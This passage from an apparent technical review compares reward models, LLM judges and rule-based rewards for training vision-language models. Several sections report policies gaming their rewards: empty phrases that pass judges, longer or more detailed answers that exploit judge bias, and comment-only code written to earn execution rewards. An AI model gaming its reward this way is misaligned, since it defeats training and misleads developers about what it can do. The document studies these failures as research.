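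reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

The result term is 1 if the model picks the response that people preferred. A well-formatted output earns 2 if it is correct and consistent and 1.5 if it is correct but inconsistent, while a wrong output earns at most 0.5. The consistency term, which a second model checks, was added because the model would sometimes argue that response 2 was better and then answer "1". Such contradictions suggest that a model's written reasons may have little to do with its verdict.

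Because the two-way choice was easy, normalizing the rewards could also destabilize training. In a batch with 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −16. The researchers set any advantage beyond ±3 to zero. This kept training stable, but the model learns nothing from the only mistake in such a batch.

BaseReward compared the two designs on the same preference data. The version that writes an analysis was far better on coding (79.6% against 49.3%), while the version that outputs a number was better on VL-RewardBench's general questions (79.8% against 64.8%). But writing analyses takes a lot of compute. In BaseReward's experiments, ranking eight responses with R1-Reward took 56 analyses, one for each ordered pair. A model that reads two responses together may also favor whichever comes first, a bias it can't have if it scores each response alone.

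Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, put all the candidate responses into one sequence and output a number for each. The loss becomes

loss = −log( exp(r_best) / Σ exp(r_i) )

When a reward model scores two responses jointly, its loss is identical to the preference loss. Scoring four responses jointly takes about a quarter of the time needed to score them separately, because the model processes the image once instead of four times. Joint scoring raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with one underlying model, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with another.

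### Scoring individual steps

All the models so far judge a response as a whole, whereas a process reward model scores the steps within it. Perceval, introduced in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), checks each claim about the image against the image and lists the passages that are wrong. It was trained on error annotations by Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than preference pairs.

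During GRPO, the researchers lower the advantage A of every token in a listed passage:

A′ = A − α × |A|, with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.5, a misread passage drops from +1 to +0.5 in a correct response and from −1 to −1.5 in a wrong one. Even at α = 1, the passage in the correct response only falls to zero, so a misreading that led to the right answer by luck can lose all its reinforcement but never receives a penalty.

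A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with Perceval scored about 4 points higher than one trained with plain GRPO on visual search, 3 points higher on mathematics and charts, and 1 point higher on other perception tasks. The researchers applied Perceval only to perception data, so the gain in mathematics suggests that part of the difficulty there was reading the figure.

### Scoring the text and ignoring the image

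A reward model can fit its training pairs without using the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three vision-language preference datasets. Average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset fell by only 1.2 points when they removed the images from both training and testing, and by 2.8 points when they removed them only from testing.

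Accuracy fell when the data changed. With images available throughout, it averaged 91.4% on pairs from the training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID generalized worst, scoring 100% on POVID and as low as 47.8% elsewhere. POVID's makers produced the rejected responses by inserting hallucinations into good answers. These insertions often add description that the question didn't ask for, so a model can spot the rejected response from its wording.

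To see how much the reward model relied on such shortcuts, the researchers split each unfamiliar test set by whether a reward model trained without images got the pair right. The ordinary reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of that gap would exist without shortcuts, since some pairs are hard for any model. But when the researchers gave more weight in training to pairs that the text-only model got wrong, accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, which supports the view that shortcuts were part of the problem.

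If the reward model barely uses the photograph, the policy being trained can earn as much reward for a fluent description of a typical street as for an accurate description of the street shown.

### Length, style and unfamiliar tasks

Length is the best-known shortcut of this kind. Li, Wen and colleagues found that the longer response was preferred in 67.8% of pairs in one dataset and 31.5% in another, so the direction of the bias depends on the data. Balancing the lengths reduced the text-only models' accuracy only slightly, so subtler cues remained. The BaseReward team divided scores by the logarithm of the response's length and saw no improvement.

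Reward models trained on the same data can have opposite biases. Li, Fan and colleagues trained scoring heads on their edited captions, most of which matched the originals in length. On the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the head on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8%, while the head on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The correlation between score and length had opposite signs in the two models. A high score in that category is therefore weak evidence of good judgment about safety.

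Style can mislead a reward model just as badly. The same researchers paired human captions with a model's captions for the same images and labeled the human ones as preferred. The scoring head trained on these pairs got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, which is worse than guessing. It had learned to tell whether a human or the model had written a caption, and when choosing among new captions, it picked ones with more hallucinations.

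Other failures come from gaps in the training data. BaseReward scored 50.3% on coding, about what guessing would give, and its developers blame the lack of coding pairs. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Omni-Reward* that most reward models offer little support for video or audio. *RoboReward* (2026) tests vision-language models as scorers of robot tasks and finds that their results are far behind those for images or text.

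### Benchmark scores in 2026

When *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) came out in February 2025, the best models scored 72% on it. Newer tests are harder and cover video and generated images. In April 2026, Yang, Ma and colleagues averaged scores across six benchmarks. In May 2026, *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced 2,100 pairs of long responses about videos, matched in length to within 25%.

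| Scorer | Output | Six-benchmark average | Video pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B, joint scoring | Number | 71.2 | not tested |
| VideoDRM | Number | not tested | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 (average), GPT-5.2 (video) | Written verdict | 69.5 | 62.9 |
| R1-Reward | Written verdict | 66.5 | 49.8 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Number | 63.0 | 58.9 |

The two leading reward models have 4 and 8 billion parameters and slightly outscore much larger general models, although newer general models have since appeared. VideoDRM's advantage probably comes from its data. Wei and colleagues built 35,000 video pairs from questions with known answers, treating a correct response as preferred and a wrong one as rejected, so they in effect used a rule to train a reward model. R1-Reward, which was trained on image pairs, scored far lower on video.

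General models are ahead at judging generated images. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4%, while ImageReward, an older model trained on human preferences, scored 54.0%. Human experts agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

Studies disagree on how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between a scorer's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the responses it selected on other tasks. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relation among their scoring heads. Two that tied on Multimodal RewardBench differed by 6.4 points in detecting hallucinations. Another, trained on the policy's own correct and incorrect outputs, had the lowest VL-RewardBench score of three but was the only one to select captions with clearly fewer invented objects. These results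 can both be true if a benchmark separates poor scorers from good ones but can't rank scorers of similar quality. A developer choosing between two similar reward models would learn more by testing them on the policy's own responses.

### Over-optimization

Even a fairly accurate reward model becomes less reliable as a policy trains against it. Gao and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in 2022, using text only. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

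The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant α sets the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score is 1.0 at d = 1, peaks at 1.36 near d = 2.7, falls back to 0.98 at d = 5 and reaches zero at about 7.4. By then the policy is no better than when it started.

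Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. A KL penalty, which GRPO also uses, did not improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like early stopping. DeepSeek applied early stopping directly by using preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

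Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never decline. The observed decline therefore suggests that the proxy has errors that optimization can exploit, such as overrating long answers. Skipping the reward model and training the policy directly on preference pairs does not solve the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits those methods.

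Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak changes with more data. They again used text, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons brings half of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000.

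Aouad and colleagues selected among stored responses instead of training a policy, and their gold model labeled every pair by the same standard. Multimodal preference data are less consistent, and if a shortcut is present throughout the data, adding more of the same data may not remove it. Li, Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that it was not the decisive factor in how well a reward model transferred to other datasets.

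## Language models used as judges

A reward model learns its standard from preference pairs, so changing the standard means collecting new pairs and training again. Developers give a judge its standard as written instructions in the prompt, along with the material to grade. The judge writes a verdict, and a short program turns it into a number.

For the street photograph with seven cars, the instruction might read "Decide whether the response gives the same number as the reference answer. Reply YES or NO." If a response ends with "so there are seven vehicles" and the judge replies YES, the reward is 1. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this kind of judge as a function:

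J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}

Here q is the question, a* the reference answer and o the response.

### Choices in the design

A judge without a reference answer can grade tasks that nobody has answered in advance, but it has to work out the right answer itself. If it miscounts the cars in an image, it rewards responses with the same miscount.

Some judges grade one response at a time, while others choose between two. A pairwise prompt in *Lost in Translation* (2026) begins "You are a strict and fair judge for vision-language tasks" and then presents an image, a question, and answers A and B. Choosing the better response is often easier than applying a ten-point scale consistently to thousands of responses. But GRPO needs a number for each response, and comparing every pair in a group takes far more calls than grading each response once, as R1-Reward showed.

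A judge can give one overall grade or answer separate questions, such as whether a description names the main objects and whether it invents any. Developers call these questions a rubric, which is most useful for tasks that are partly checkable. An overall grade takes less work to produce, but developers can't tell from a 6 out of 10 whether the judge deducted points for an invented pedestrian or for clumsy wording.

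Developers also decide whether the judge sees the image. A text-only judge can compare "seven vehicles" with a reference answer of 7. If the response adds that one of the vehicles is red, that judge can't check the claim unless the reference mentions it.

### Where judges end and rules or reward models begin

*VTOOL-R1* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions about charts and tables. A language model only decides whether an answer matches the stored one, and the paper calls the result a "pseudo rule-based reward". *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) first uses a program to compare the answers. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, decides whether the two mean the same only if the program finds no match.

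A model that checks equivalence is both a verifier and a judge, because "verifier" describes the task and "judge" describes a way of doing it. For training, this distinction matters less than which part of the decision the policy can influence. Under a fixed rule, the policy can change only the value being compared, but when a model makes the comparison, the policy's words are part of that model's input and can also affect how it compares.

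| Design | What the policy's wording can change |
|---|---|
| A program extracts the number and compares it | The number |
| A model extracts the number and a program compares it | The number, and which number the model picks out |
| A model compares a short extracted answer with the reference | The verdict, through a few words |
| A model grades the whole response against the reference | The verdict, through anything in the response |
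| A model grades the whole response without a reference | The verdict, and what the judge takes to be correct |

When a language model extracts the answer from a response and a program checks it, only the check is rule-based. For example, if the response is "There are 6 or 7 cars" and the reference answer is 7, the model may extract 7, and the program will then confirm the match.

In Thyme, a program checks each answer first and passes only the ones it rejects to the judge. The judge can then accept "seven" where the stored answer is "7". This arrangement gives less protection than it seems to, because nearly every wrong answer also reaches the judge. The program saves computation on correct answers but does nothing to stop the judge from accepting wrong ones.

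A judge fine-tuned on preferences has features of both a judge and a learned reward model. Proxy-GRM, which Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Rationale Matters*, reads two responses, writes its own criteria, applies them and names a winner. It works like a judge, but it learned from preference pairs which response should win, so by the source of its standards it is a reward model. The policy's outputs may sway it through wording that misleads a model that follows instructions, or through features that happened to go with winning in the training pairs, such as length. One can check whether it still works as a judge by rewriting the instruction and seeing whether its verdicts follow the new wording.

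### What a judge can do that a rule cannot

Judges handle differences in wording much better than rules do. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on VerifyBench, a set of responses with human-checked labels and answers that include numbers, expressions, multiple-choice letters and text. The rule-based Math-Verify classified 67.0% of the responses correctly, compared with 94.2% for GPT-4o and 89.1% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. The advantage was smaller on a harder version of the test, where Math-Verify reached 76.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 78.3%. Qwen2.5-3B scored slightly below Math-Verify on that version.

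The same judge can also apply new criteria as soon as someone writes them down. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-30B without further training on several such tasks, changing only the prompt. The model's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to both possible verdicts, was 72.8 for recognizing unsafe images. On two tests of whether an image matches its description, it scored 80.0 and 55.1. Developers can therefore use a judge without preference data, but they still need some labeled examples to check whether it works on their task.

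### Computing cost

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a rule-based reward with a language model judge when training models to find errors in generated images. In one version, the model drew a box around the error, and a program scored the box by IoU. In the other, the model described the error in words, and Qwen3-4B, a small language model, decided whether the description matched a stored one.

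The program took 0.021 milliseconds per response and the judge took 20.2, nearly a thousand times as long. At those speeds, scoring the more than five million responses in R1-Zero's training would take under two minutes with the program and about 30 hours with the judge. A whole training step slowed much less, from 8.1 minutes with the program to 10.3 with the judge, because generating the responses and updating the model take most of the time. Memory use per processor rose from 49 to 57 gigabytes.

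Those figures are for a small judge that takes only text as input. A judge that outputs a single word needs about as much compute as a reward model of the same size, since both process the input once. A judge needs more compute if it generates several hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict, or if it is a much larger network processing a high-resolution image.

### Order, length and self-preference

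Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. *Lost in Translation* measures order bias as the change in a judge's accuracy when the two answers swap places. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested five multimodal judges, which varied widely in how often they kept their verdict after such a swap. Length swayed the judges even more, and some strongly favored a wordier version of a response with the same meaning.

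Both biases also appear in speech. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the first response by 4.7%, while people leaned slightly toward the second. People also preferred longer responses, with a measured preference of 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for AI judges.

In reinforcement learning, some of these biases do more harm than others because the policy can exploit them more easily. The policy can't choose where its answer appears in a comparison, so shuffling the order turns order bias into random noise. But it can easily exploit length bias by writing longer answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) also links judges' over-reliance on text to a bias toward answers that seem more informative. A policy can exploit this bias by adding detail, whether or not the detail is in the image.

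Letting the judge reason before judging helps with most biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter text model and reports that reasoning raised its resistance to several biases from 83–91% to 91–94%. These figures exclude length bias, which the paper calls challenging and which is the easiest for a policy to exploit.

Lee and colleagues also found that judges tended to give their own responses higher scores. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that self-preference is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own text simply because that text is better. In training, the policy may drift toward the judge's style. If developers then use the same judge to evaluate the finished model, the drift will look like an improvement.

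### Judges that overlook the image

A judge that receives the image may still make little use of it. Lee and colleagues had 26 models grade responses from 1 to 10, then altered the image or the question and asked for a new grade. For each case they calculated how much of the possible drop occurred:

drop = max(0, y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

The original grade is y and the new grade is ŷ. If a judge gives a description of the street photograph a 9, then a 7 when given only a black image, the drop is (9 − 7)/(9 − 1) = 0.25. A fall to the lowest grade gives a drop of 1.

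| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Wrong image | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B, trained as a judge | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
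| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Almost every judge noticed when the question didn't match the response, which it could do from the text alone. They did less well with images. When given neither the image nor the question, GPT-5.1 still gave the response most of its original grade, so it must have been grading how the response read. Newer models have replaced the ones at the top of the table, but models of the same generation differ so much that general ability is a poor guide to how well a model judges.

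One objection is that a judge cannot grade sensibly without the image. Lee and colleagues therefore let three judges decline to answer. The judges declined in 7% to 26% of cases, and the results for the remaining cases barely changed.

Telling the judge to set criteria, inspect each input separately and only then decide raised the overall reliability of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.66 to 0.73 and that of GPT-5 mini from 0.61 to 0.65. Telling the judge only to check every input helped those two models less and made a smaller version of LLaVA-Critic worse.

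Judges also changed their grades when Lee and colleagues wrote words from the question onto the image, although this has no bearing on the quality of the response. The average shift they measured would change a grade of 8 by about 0.9 points. Some of that shift is random, since grades also varied between repeated runs on the same input. A policy that generates images can put words into the picture itself, unlike one that answers questions about photographs.

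### Empty answers that pass as correct

Judging is easier with a reference answer, but the judge can still fail badly. When one of Zhao and colleagues' training runs collapsed, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

The researchers then submitted ten such strings, including a colon and a single space, as responses to text-only questions in mathematics and general reasoning, so every acceptance was a false positive. They also measured each judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

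| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. Ordinary responses almost always contain an answer, so a judge's performance on them is weak evidence of how it will handle a response without one.

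Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 to 14 billion, which combined few false positives with good agreement. Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped much more in mathematics than in general reasoning. It cut the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to interpret the answer. One possible explanation for the improvement is that a judge that sees both the question and the correct answer partly grades whether those two fit together.

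Retraining was the most effective remedy. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result. The new model, Master-RM-7B, rejected nearly all the empty responses, although none of the ten test strings appeared among the added fragments. The researchers didn't test phrases at the end of a response that suggest careful work, such as a claim to have checked the result. The problem also occurs in multimodal training, where an answer to a counting question fooled the judge used to train GLM, a multimodal model.

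### Grading the reasoning in Thyme

Thyme is a 7-billion-parameter model that can write code to crop, rotate or enlarge an image before it answers. Its developers tried two ways of having Qwen2.5-VL-72B grade the reasoning as well as the answer. For a consistency score, the judge checked whether the last 500 characters of the reasoning agreed with the final answer. For a quality score, it graded the writing and logic of the full reasoning. Either score replaced the consistency term in R1-Reward's formula, so it counted only if the answer was correct.

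The model averaged 63.6 over seven benchmark scores when it was rewarded only for the result and format. Adding the consistency score raised the average to 65.7, while adding the quality score lowered it to 62.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the quality score being "highly subjective and easy to 'hack'". The 0.7-point difference could also be chance, but the quality score took extra computation without improving the average.

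GRPO gives a judge's score more influence than the formula suggests. Thyme sampled four responses per question, and when all four are correct and well formatted, the judge's scores alone determine the update, even if they differ only slightly. A correct response can then become less probable because the judge rated another one as better written.

The consistency score has the same influence in such a group, but the judge answers a much narrower question. The policy can raise the score by making the end of its reasoning lead to its answer, which is what the developers wanted. Early in training, the result reward averaged about 0.5 and the consistency score only 0.15, which means many correct answers didn't follow from the reasoning before them. By the end, the averages were about 0.7 and 0.35. The judge never checked whether the reasoning described the image correctly, so reasoning that misread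 the image could still earn the bonus if it led to the right answer.

Rewards for intermediate steps can also have unintended effects when a program computes them. A reward for code that ran without errors led Thyme to write unnecessary code, including blocks that contained only comments. The average score still rose to 64.5, but the score on a hallucination test fell from 58.2 to 52.2, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward brought no gain. In VTool-R1, penalties for failed tool calls taught the policy to stop using tools, and Wu and colleagues went back to rewarding only the final answer.

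### Training better judges

Developers can also train a judge for its task. At Meta, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B on six tasks that require a yes-or-no verdict on a single image, covering visual quality, safety and how well the image matches a text. They trained one version to imitate the correct verdicts. They trained another, MT-RL-Judge, with GRPO, rewarding it for writing out its reasoning in the required format and for reaching the correct verdict. They then tested both versions on a format neither was trained on, in which the judge chooses between two images.

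| Judge | Average on the six training tasks | Match with text, two images | Safety, two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Imitation of correct verdicts | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| MT-RL-Judge | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

The two methods did equally well on the tasks used in training. On the new format, the judge trained by imitation did far worse on safety than the untrained model, so it had lost some of its ability to follow instructions. MT-RL-Judge kept that ability and beat the untrained model by 9 points on safety, but by only 1 point on matching images with text.

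OmniVerifier-M1 judges whether a generated image satisfies its prompt and, if not, where the error is. Versions built on Qwen3-VL-8B were about equally accurate on ViVerBench, a test of such verdicts, whether they were trained with the IoU rule (0.671) or with a language model that compared written explanations (0.670). The rule therefore removed the need for a second model without reducing accuracy. Zhang, Liu and their co-authors also say that the rule inherently prevents reward hacking, but the detection metric in VLM-R1 shows that this claim is too strong.

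In these runs, a model earned credit for its box only if it had first reached the right verdict, so a weak judge got little training in locating errors. Zhang and colleagues copied the faulty images and used the copies to train the model separately on this task. This raised the score to 0.680, from 0.654 before any of this training. The score for judging counts rose from 0.489 to 0.565, but the score for judging maze solutions fell from 0.420 to 0.380.

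Proxy-GRM's developers wanted to improve the criteria that the judge writes before its verdict. A judge can pick the right response and then write criteria that merely justify the choice. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave the criteria to a second, frozen model, the proxy, and rewarded the judge if the proxy also picked the preferred response:

reward = verdict + proxy + 0.5 × format

The verdict and proxy terms are +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, and the format term is 1 or 0. The proxy reward raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.2% to 75.2%. It raised accuracy by 0.3 points on another benchmark and made no difference on a third. A proxy trained only by imitation worked better than one also trained by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts. Accuracy was 73.4% with the second proxy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the verdict had taught it to reach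 correct choices without following the criteria closely.

Proxy-GRM also tested its criteria on models that had played no part in the training. An ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.9% on VL-RewardBench with its own criteria and 54.1% with Proxy-GRM's. Most of that improvement didn't depend on the proxy, since criteria from a version trained without it raised the score to 52.3%. The judge writes its criteria after reading both responses, so it can tailor them to the one it prefers. Another model may then pick the same winner even if the criteria are no good for other responses.

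## The three sources tested against one another

The most direct way to compare reward sources is to train copies of one policy on the same prompts, changing only the reward. Few multimodal studies have done this. The fullest comparison is in *BaseReward*, where Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller policy with their 7-billion-parameter reward model.

### One policy, four rewards

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with GRPO for one pass through the data and sampled eight responses per prompt. The prompts covered perception, charts and reasoning, and each had a stored answer, so a rule and a reward model could score the same responses.

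In one run, a response earned 1 if it exactly matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. In another, BaseReward's score was the reward. A third run used R1-Reward, the model that writes an analysis before choosing between two responses. The last run used a hybrid:

reward = 1 if the response matches the stored answer, otherwise σ(BaseReward's score)

R1-Reward chooses between two responses, so to get one score per response, the researchers compared each response with the seven others, in both orders, and added up its preference scores. This requires 8 × 7 = 56 written analyses per prompt, and would require 240 with 16 responses. Zhang and colleagues report that a large part of the training time went to waiting for R1-Reward.

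| Reward in training | MathVista | Hallucination | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision | Average of all nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 43.1 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 58.3 |
| Exact match | 63.1 | 46.3 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 58.5 |
| R1-Reward | 61.2 | 44.9 | 82.7 | 51.4 | 59.2 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 45.4 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Hybrid | 64.3 | 47.5 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |

MathVista tests mathematics with figures, while LLaVA-Wild and WildVision test conversation about images. Exact match was the only one of the three unmixed rewards that improved mathematics. It also reduced hallucination the most, but it made the model worse at conversation. BaseReward clearly improved conversation and slightly worsened mathematics. The hybrid had the best or joint-best score on eight of the nine measures.

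One likely reason for the hybrid's lead is that it still ranks the responses when all eight are wrong, whereas exact match gives no update. But the hybrid can also reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct and BaseReward's scores for the other three become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The advantages are +1.09, +0.78, −0.47 and −1.41, so the wrong answer scored 0.9 is reinforced about 70% as strongly as the correct one. Under exact match, all three wrong answers would get −0.58.

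The hybrid's lead may also be partly due to how strict the rule is. Exact match gives 0 to a correct answer in different words, while the hybrid uses BaseReward's score instead. A rule that recognizes equivalent answers might have narrowed the gap, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

The experiment has other limits. It used one small model and one short run per reward, and many of the differences are only a point or two, so some could be due to chance. The researchers were also testing their own reward model, BaseReward. They write that it beat R1-Reward on every benchmark, but their table shows R1-Reward slightly ahead on MathVista and on MMBench, a general test. V*, a visual search benchmark, was used for both training prompts and testing, although no reward changed its score by more than a point.

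The experiment also did not include a prompted general-purpose judge. R1-Reward writes verdicts as a judge does, but it learned its criteria from preference pairs. No later multimodal experiment appears to have trained one policy with a rule, a reward model and a prompted judge in turn.

*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) fills part of that gap for image generation. In it, a language model learns to choose an image generator's settings. The main reward came from Gemini 3 Flash, which compared every pair of images in a group in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Each image's win rate became its reward. The alternative was HPSv3, a reward model trained on 1.17 million human comparisons of images. HPSv3 favored attractive images that did not follow the prompt, so the researchers judged it a poor training signal. This single case suggests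 that a prompted judge can be the better choice even when a reward model has plenty of human data.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Comparisons of rules with reward models usually change the prompts along with the reward, because they apply rules to mathematics problems and reward models to conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompts and the reward separately, but its experiment is text-only and uses the older algorithm PPO.

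Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions on many subjects collected from the web, or open-ended chat requests with no reference answer. A rule checked the mathematics, and a small language model checked answers to the web questions against the references. The 8-billion-parameter reward model received no reference answers.

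| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
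| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of reward made little difference to the mathematics scores. The chat run scored almost as high on MATH500 as the rule-based run, even though only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The conversation scores differed by a factor of two. They rose as the prompts became more open-ended, but only with the reward model. On mathematics prompts, switching from the rule to the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, presumably because solutions to a competition problem differ little except in the answer.

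A language model graded the conversations, so the reward model could simply have trained the policy to produce responses that such graders score highly. Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash regrade three of the runs. Its scores were much lower, but the chat run was still well ahead, with 21.9 on AlpacaEval 2 against 8.9 for the rule-based run. The chat run also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

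The AIME scores are thin evidence for the researchers' conclusion that a rule still helps with the hardest mathematics. When they repeated one configuration with a different random seed, its AIME score changed by 1.5 points, almost as much as the rule's 1.8-point lead over the reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward model scored higher than the rule, reaching 14.9 on mathematics prompts and 15.7 on chat prompts, compared with 13.5 for the rule.

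These findings seem to conflict with the multimodal experiment, where BaseReward did not improve mathematics. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Yin and colleagues began with a base model, and training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. Such a quick gain from unrelated prompts suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had, and many kinds of reward may do that. The result is weak evidence about a long run on hard problems, such as DeepSeek's, where the policy has to find solutions it could rarely produce before.

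The order of training mattered too. Training on mathematics with the rule first, then on chat with the reward model, gave 83.2 on MATH500, the best of any 4-billion-parameter run, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2.

### Rewards for robots

A robot's task has no stored answer to compare an attempt with. To reward a robot for opening a drawer, engineers either have a person label every attempt or write a program that measures success. *RoboReward* describes such programs as complex, brittle and the product of long trial and error. It trains vision-language models to grade a video of an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

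The researchers compared a rule-based reward with a learned one only in simulation, where the exact outcome is available. They trained a vision-language model to predict the simulator's scores from video, then used its predictions as the reward on three tasks. Predicted progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, but predictions of plain success or failure worked much worse. Giving credit for partial progress therefore helped when the reward was learned.

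On a real robot arm, they compared three rewards but included no hand-written one. The figures are success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human label, success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The researchers prompted Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model, to give grades, so it served as a judge. RoboReward 8B gained eight more successes than the judge on the first task and seven more on the second. It gained five fewer than human labels on the first task and two fewer on the second, but these differences are too small to be sure of with 20 trials.

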